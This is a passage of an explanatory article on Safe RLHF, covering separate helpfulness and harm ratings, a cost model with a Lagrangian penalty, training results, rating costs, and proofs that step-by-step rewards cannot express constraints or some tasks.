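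If a rater never ranks a reply labelled "safe" as more harmful than one labelled "harmful", each pair has 12 possible sets of answers. This raises the maximum information per pair from 1 bit to about 3.6 bits. The labels also let the rater report that both replies are harmful.

Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness answers and a separate cost model on the harm answers. For each pair, the cost model minimises

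−log σ[C(y₁) − C(y₂)] − log σ[s₁ · C(y₁)] − log σ[s₂ · C(y₂)]

where y₁ is the more harmful reply, C is the predicted cost and σ is the logistic function. The label s is 1 for a harmful reply and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push the cost of harmful replies above zero and that of safe replies below it, as if the rater had compared each reply with an imaginary one on the borderline. Comparisons alone would leave the scale without a zero, and the designer would have nowhere to set a limit.

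The chatbot then trains to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost at or below a limit. To enforce the limit, the training procedure maximises

average reward − λ · (average cost − limit)

and adjusts the penalty λ (lambda) as it goes along. While the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more. Once the cost is below the limit, λ falls and the chatbot can concentrate on being helpful. Dai and colleagues set the limit at 0 in the first round of training and tightened it to −3 in the two later rounds. As in ordinary RLHF, another penalty kept the model close to its starting point.

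### What changed after training

The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small language model that could follow instructions but had little safety training. Before the second and third rounds, they looked for prompts that still produced harmful replies and added them to the training data.

| Measure | Alpaca-7B | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that raters labelled harmful | 53.08% | 2.45% |
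| Helpfulness rating from people | Baseline | +364 |
| Harmlessness rating from people | Baseline | +238 |
| Helpfulness rating from GPT-4 | Baseline | +245 |
| Harmlessness rating from GPT-4 | Baseline | +268 |

The ratings are Elo scores, and the gains from people's judgements correspond to winning about 89 per cent of comparisons on helpfulness and 80 per cent on harmlessness. Because helpfulness rose too, the chatbot did not become safer simply by refusing everything.

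These figures measure the whole procedure, including the extra prompts, and the baseline had no RLHF. Dai and colleagues tested the feedback format more directly by having raters judge the first-round replies again, this time with a single overall preference, and then using ordinary RLHF. Helpfulness improved noticeably, but harmlessness improved much less than with separate questions. This comparison changed the training method as well as the questions, so it can't show how much each contributed.

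Another test kept both sets of answers but replaced the adjustable λ with a fixed one. Of the seven values tried, 0.01 and 0.5 gave too little weight to harm, and 5, 10 and 100 gave it too much. The values 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjustable penalty. This suggests that adjusting λ during training helps, although the values tried were widely spaced and another fixed value might have worked as well.

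The cost model needed both the harm comparisons and the safe-or-harmful labels. When Dai and colleagues instead used the output of a plain safe-or-harmful classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved far less. Without the labels, they couldn't have told whether the chatbot had met the limit, and would have had to go back to a fixed λ.

### What the second question costs

Each prompt had between three and six replies, which the raters compared in pairs. Four replies therefore required 4 safety labels and 12 comparisons, whereas one overall verdict per pair would have required 6 comparisons. *BeaverTails*, a dataset with the same labelling scheme, contains safety labels for 333,963 question-answer pairs and 361,903 pairs of comparison data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

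Dai and colleagues don't report how long the second question took. It probably took much less time than judging a new pair, because the raters had already read both replies. They earned between $7.02 and $9.09 an hour. At $8 an hour, 20 extra seconds per pair would add about $44 per thousand pairs.

Preparation probably took more work. Raters found it hard to judge helpfulness and harm separately, so the researchers wrote two guides with examples. Only 70 of about 200 candidates passed the entry test. The developer also has to train a second model, which in this case was as large as the chatbot.

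Asking separate questions also saved some effort, because people answered them more consistently. Two raters agreed 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on harm, but only 61.7 per cent on an overall preference. If each question has a right answer and raters make mistakes independently, these rates imply that a rater is right about 81, 79 and 74 per cent of the time. The two separate answers would then give about 0.55 bits of information in total, compared with 0.18 for the overall preference. On that estimate, the second question would be worth asking even if it doubled the time per pair. The estimate is rough, because answers about helpfulness and harm may overlap, and an overall preference may have no right answer when raters weigh the two differently.

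The researchers also checked at least a tenth of each batch of answers and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90 per cent of the sample. With overall preferences, average agreement fell below 80 per cent, so raters would have had to redo much of the work.

### Limits on more than the average

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every reply to have a cost of zero or less. They limited the average cost instead because guaranteeing the safety of every reply is hard with reinforcement learning. But the average can meet the limit even when a rare reply is very harmful. If 99 replies have a cost of −4 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −3.46, which satisfies even the stricter limit of −3.

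*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three of the later methods that change how training enforces the limit. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, which bears more directly on rare disasters. SafeDPO (2025) trains the chatbot on the labelled data without reinforcement learning. The paper's own method leaves the chatbot unchanged and balances reward against cost while the chatbot writes each reply.

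*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty, so researchers disagree about whether λ needs to change during training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original approach, including the adjustable λ, to models that also take images as input.

All of this work keeps helpfulness and harm separate, but it mostly changes what happens after the raters have answered, so it provides little new evidence that asking them two questions works better than asking one. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2025) could help to settle this because its 166,800 preferences include both separate judgements and overall verdicts, which researchers could compare by training on each kind with the same method. The paper also uses the data to train a moderation system that takes the severity of harm into account, which a plain "safe" or "harmful" label leaves out.

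### When the reward is the bottleneck

If a dataset contains only overall verdicts, a better reward function can't recover the separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. A designer who collects both judgements can still lose information by combining them into a single reward.

Suppose a developer wants the most helpful chatbot whose average harm is at most 1. Any chatbot that meets the limit is better than any that exceeds it. Among those that meet it, the more helpful is better, and among those that exceed it, the less harmful is better. The table compares this ranking with two fixed penalties.

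| Chatbot | Helpfulness | Harm | Rank under the limit | Helpfulness − 1.5 × harm | Helpfulness − 2.5 × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful expert | 7 | 1 | 1st | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Average helper | 5 | 1 | 2nd | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Frequent refuser | 4 | 0 | 3rd | 4 | 4 |
| Reckless expert | 9 | 3 | 4th | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The careful expert ranks first under both penalties, as it does under any other penalty between 1 and 3. A single reward can therefore reproduce the best choice in this case, but no fixed penalty reproduces the whole order. The average helper ranks above the frequent refuser only if the penalty is below 1, and the reckless expert then ranks first.

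Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove this in general for rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Such a reward can reproduce a ranking based on several objectives only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. It can't express the aim of making the worst of several objectives as good as possible. It also can't express a limit on an objective, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy meets.

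Skalse and Abate care about the whole order of policies because training rarely finds the best one in a complex environment. If training can't reach the careful expert, a penalty of 1.5 favours the reckless expert over both chatbots that meet the limit.

Sometimes no fixed penalty can single out the best policy. Suppose the limit in the example is 2. The best option is then to act like the careful expert half the time and the reckless expert the other half, which gives a helpfulness of 8 and a harm of exactly 2. With a penalty of 1, this mixture and each expert alone all score 6. With any other penalty, one of the chatbots scores higher than the mixture.

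The right penalty also changes when other parts of the reward change. OpenAI suspected that the balance of its rewards had shifted in this way after the GPT-4o update. If the developer sets a limit instead, the requirement can stay the same while training adjusts the penalty.

Aversion to risk raises a similar problem. Skalse and Abate give the example of choosing between a certain reward of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble is worth 5.5 on average, so an ordinary reward-maximising system takes it. A risk-averse person might instead value the square root of the total reward. If the system has collected nothing so far, the certain option is then worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66, so the person prefers the certain option. If it has already collected 100, the values are 10.25 and 10.27, so the person prefers the gamble. The right action depends on what happened earlier, which a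 step-by-step reward doesn't take into account. Skalse and Abate prove that redesigning the step rewards can't produce this kind of preference in general, provided that each step counts for at least half as much as the one before.

A large penalty for a spill can make a robot avoid a dangerous route, but the robot still weighs the spill by its average effect.

Some tasks cannot be expressed by a step-by-step reward, even with one objective and no chance involved. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, and one of their examples has the same structure as the following case. A care robot should give a patient one pill a day, in the morning or in the evening. It sees the time of day but not whether the patient has already had the pill. Let a be the reward for giving the pill in the morning and b the reward for giving it in the evening, with 0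 for not giving it.

| What the robot does | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Gives the pill only in the morning | a |
| Gives the pill only in the evening | b |
| Gives it twice | a + b |
| Doesn't give it | 0 |

The evening pill is better than none only if b is above 0, and the morning pill is better than two pills only if b is below 0. No reward can satisfy both conditions, however clearly the patient's doctor has explained the rule. The designer can fix this by letting the robot see whether the patient has had the pill, because the reward can then depend on that.

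This lack of memory matters more for a robot or software agent that is rewarded for individual steps over a long task than for a chatbot that writes a single reply, because Dai and colleagues' models score the chatbot's whole text at the end.

A reward that expresses a task in one place may also fail in another. Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Skalse and Abate give the example of the instruction "always be able to return to the starting point". In a familiar building, a designer could list the rooms with no way back and penalise the robot for entering them. If somebody then locks a door, the list is wrong, although the instruction hasn't changed.
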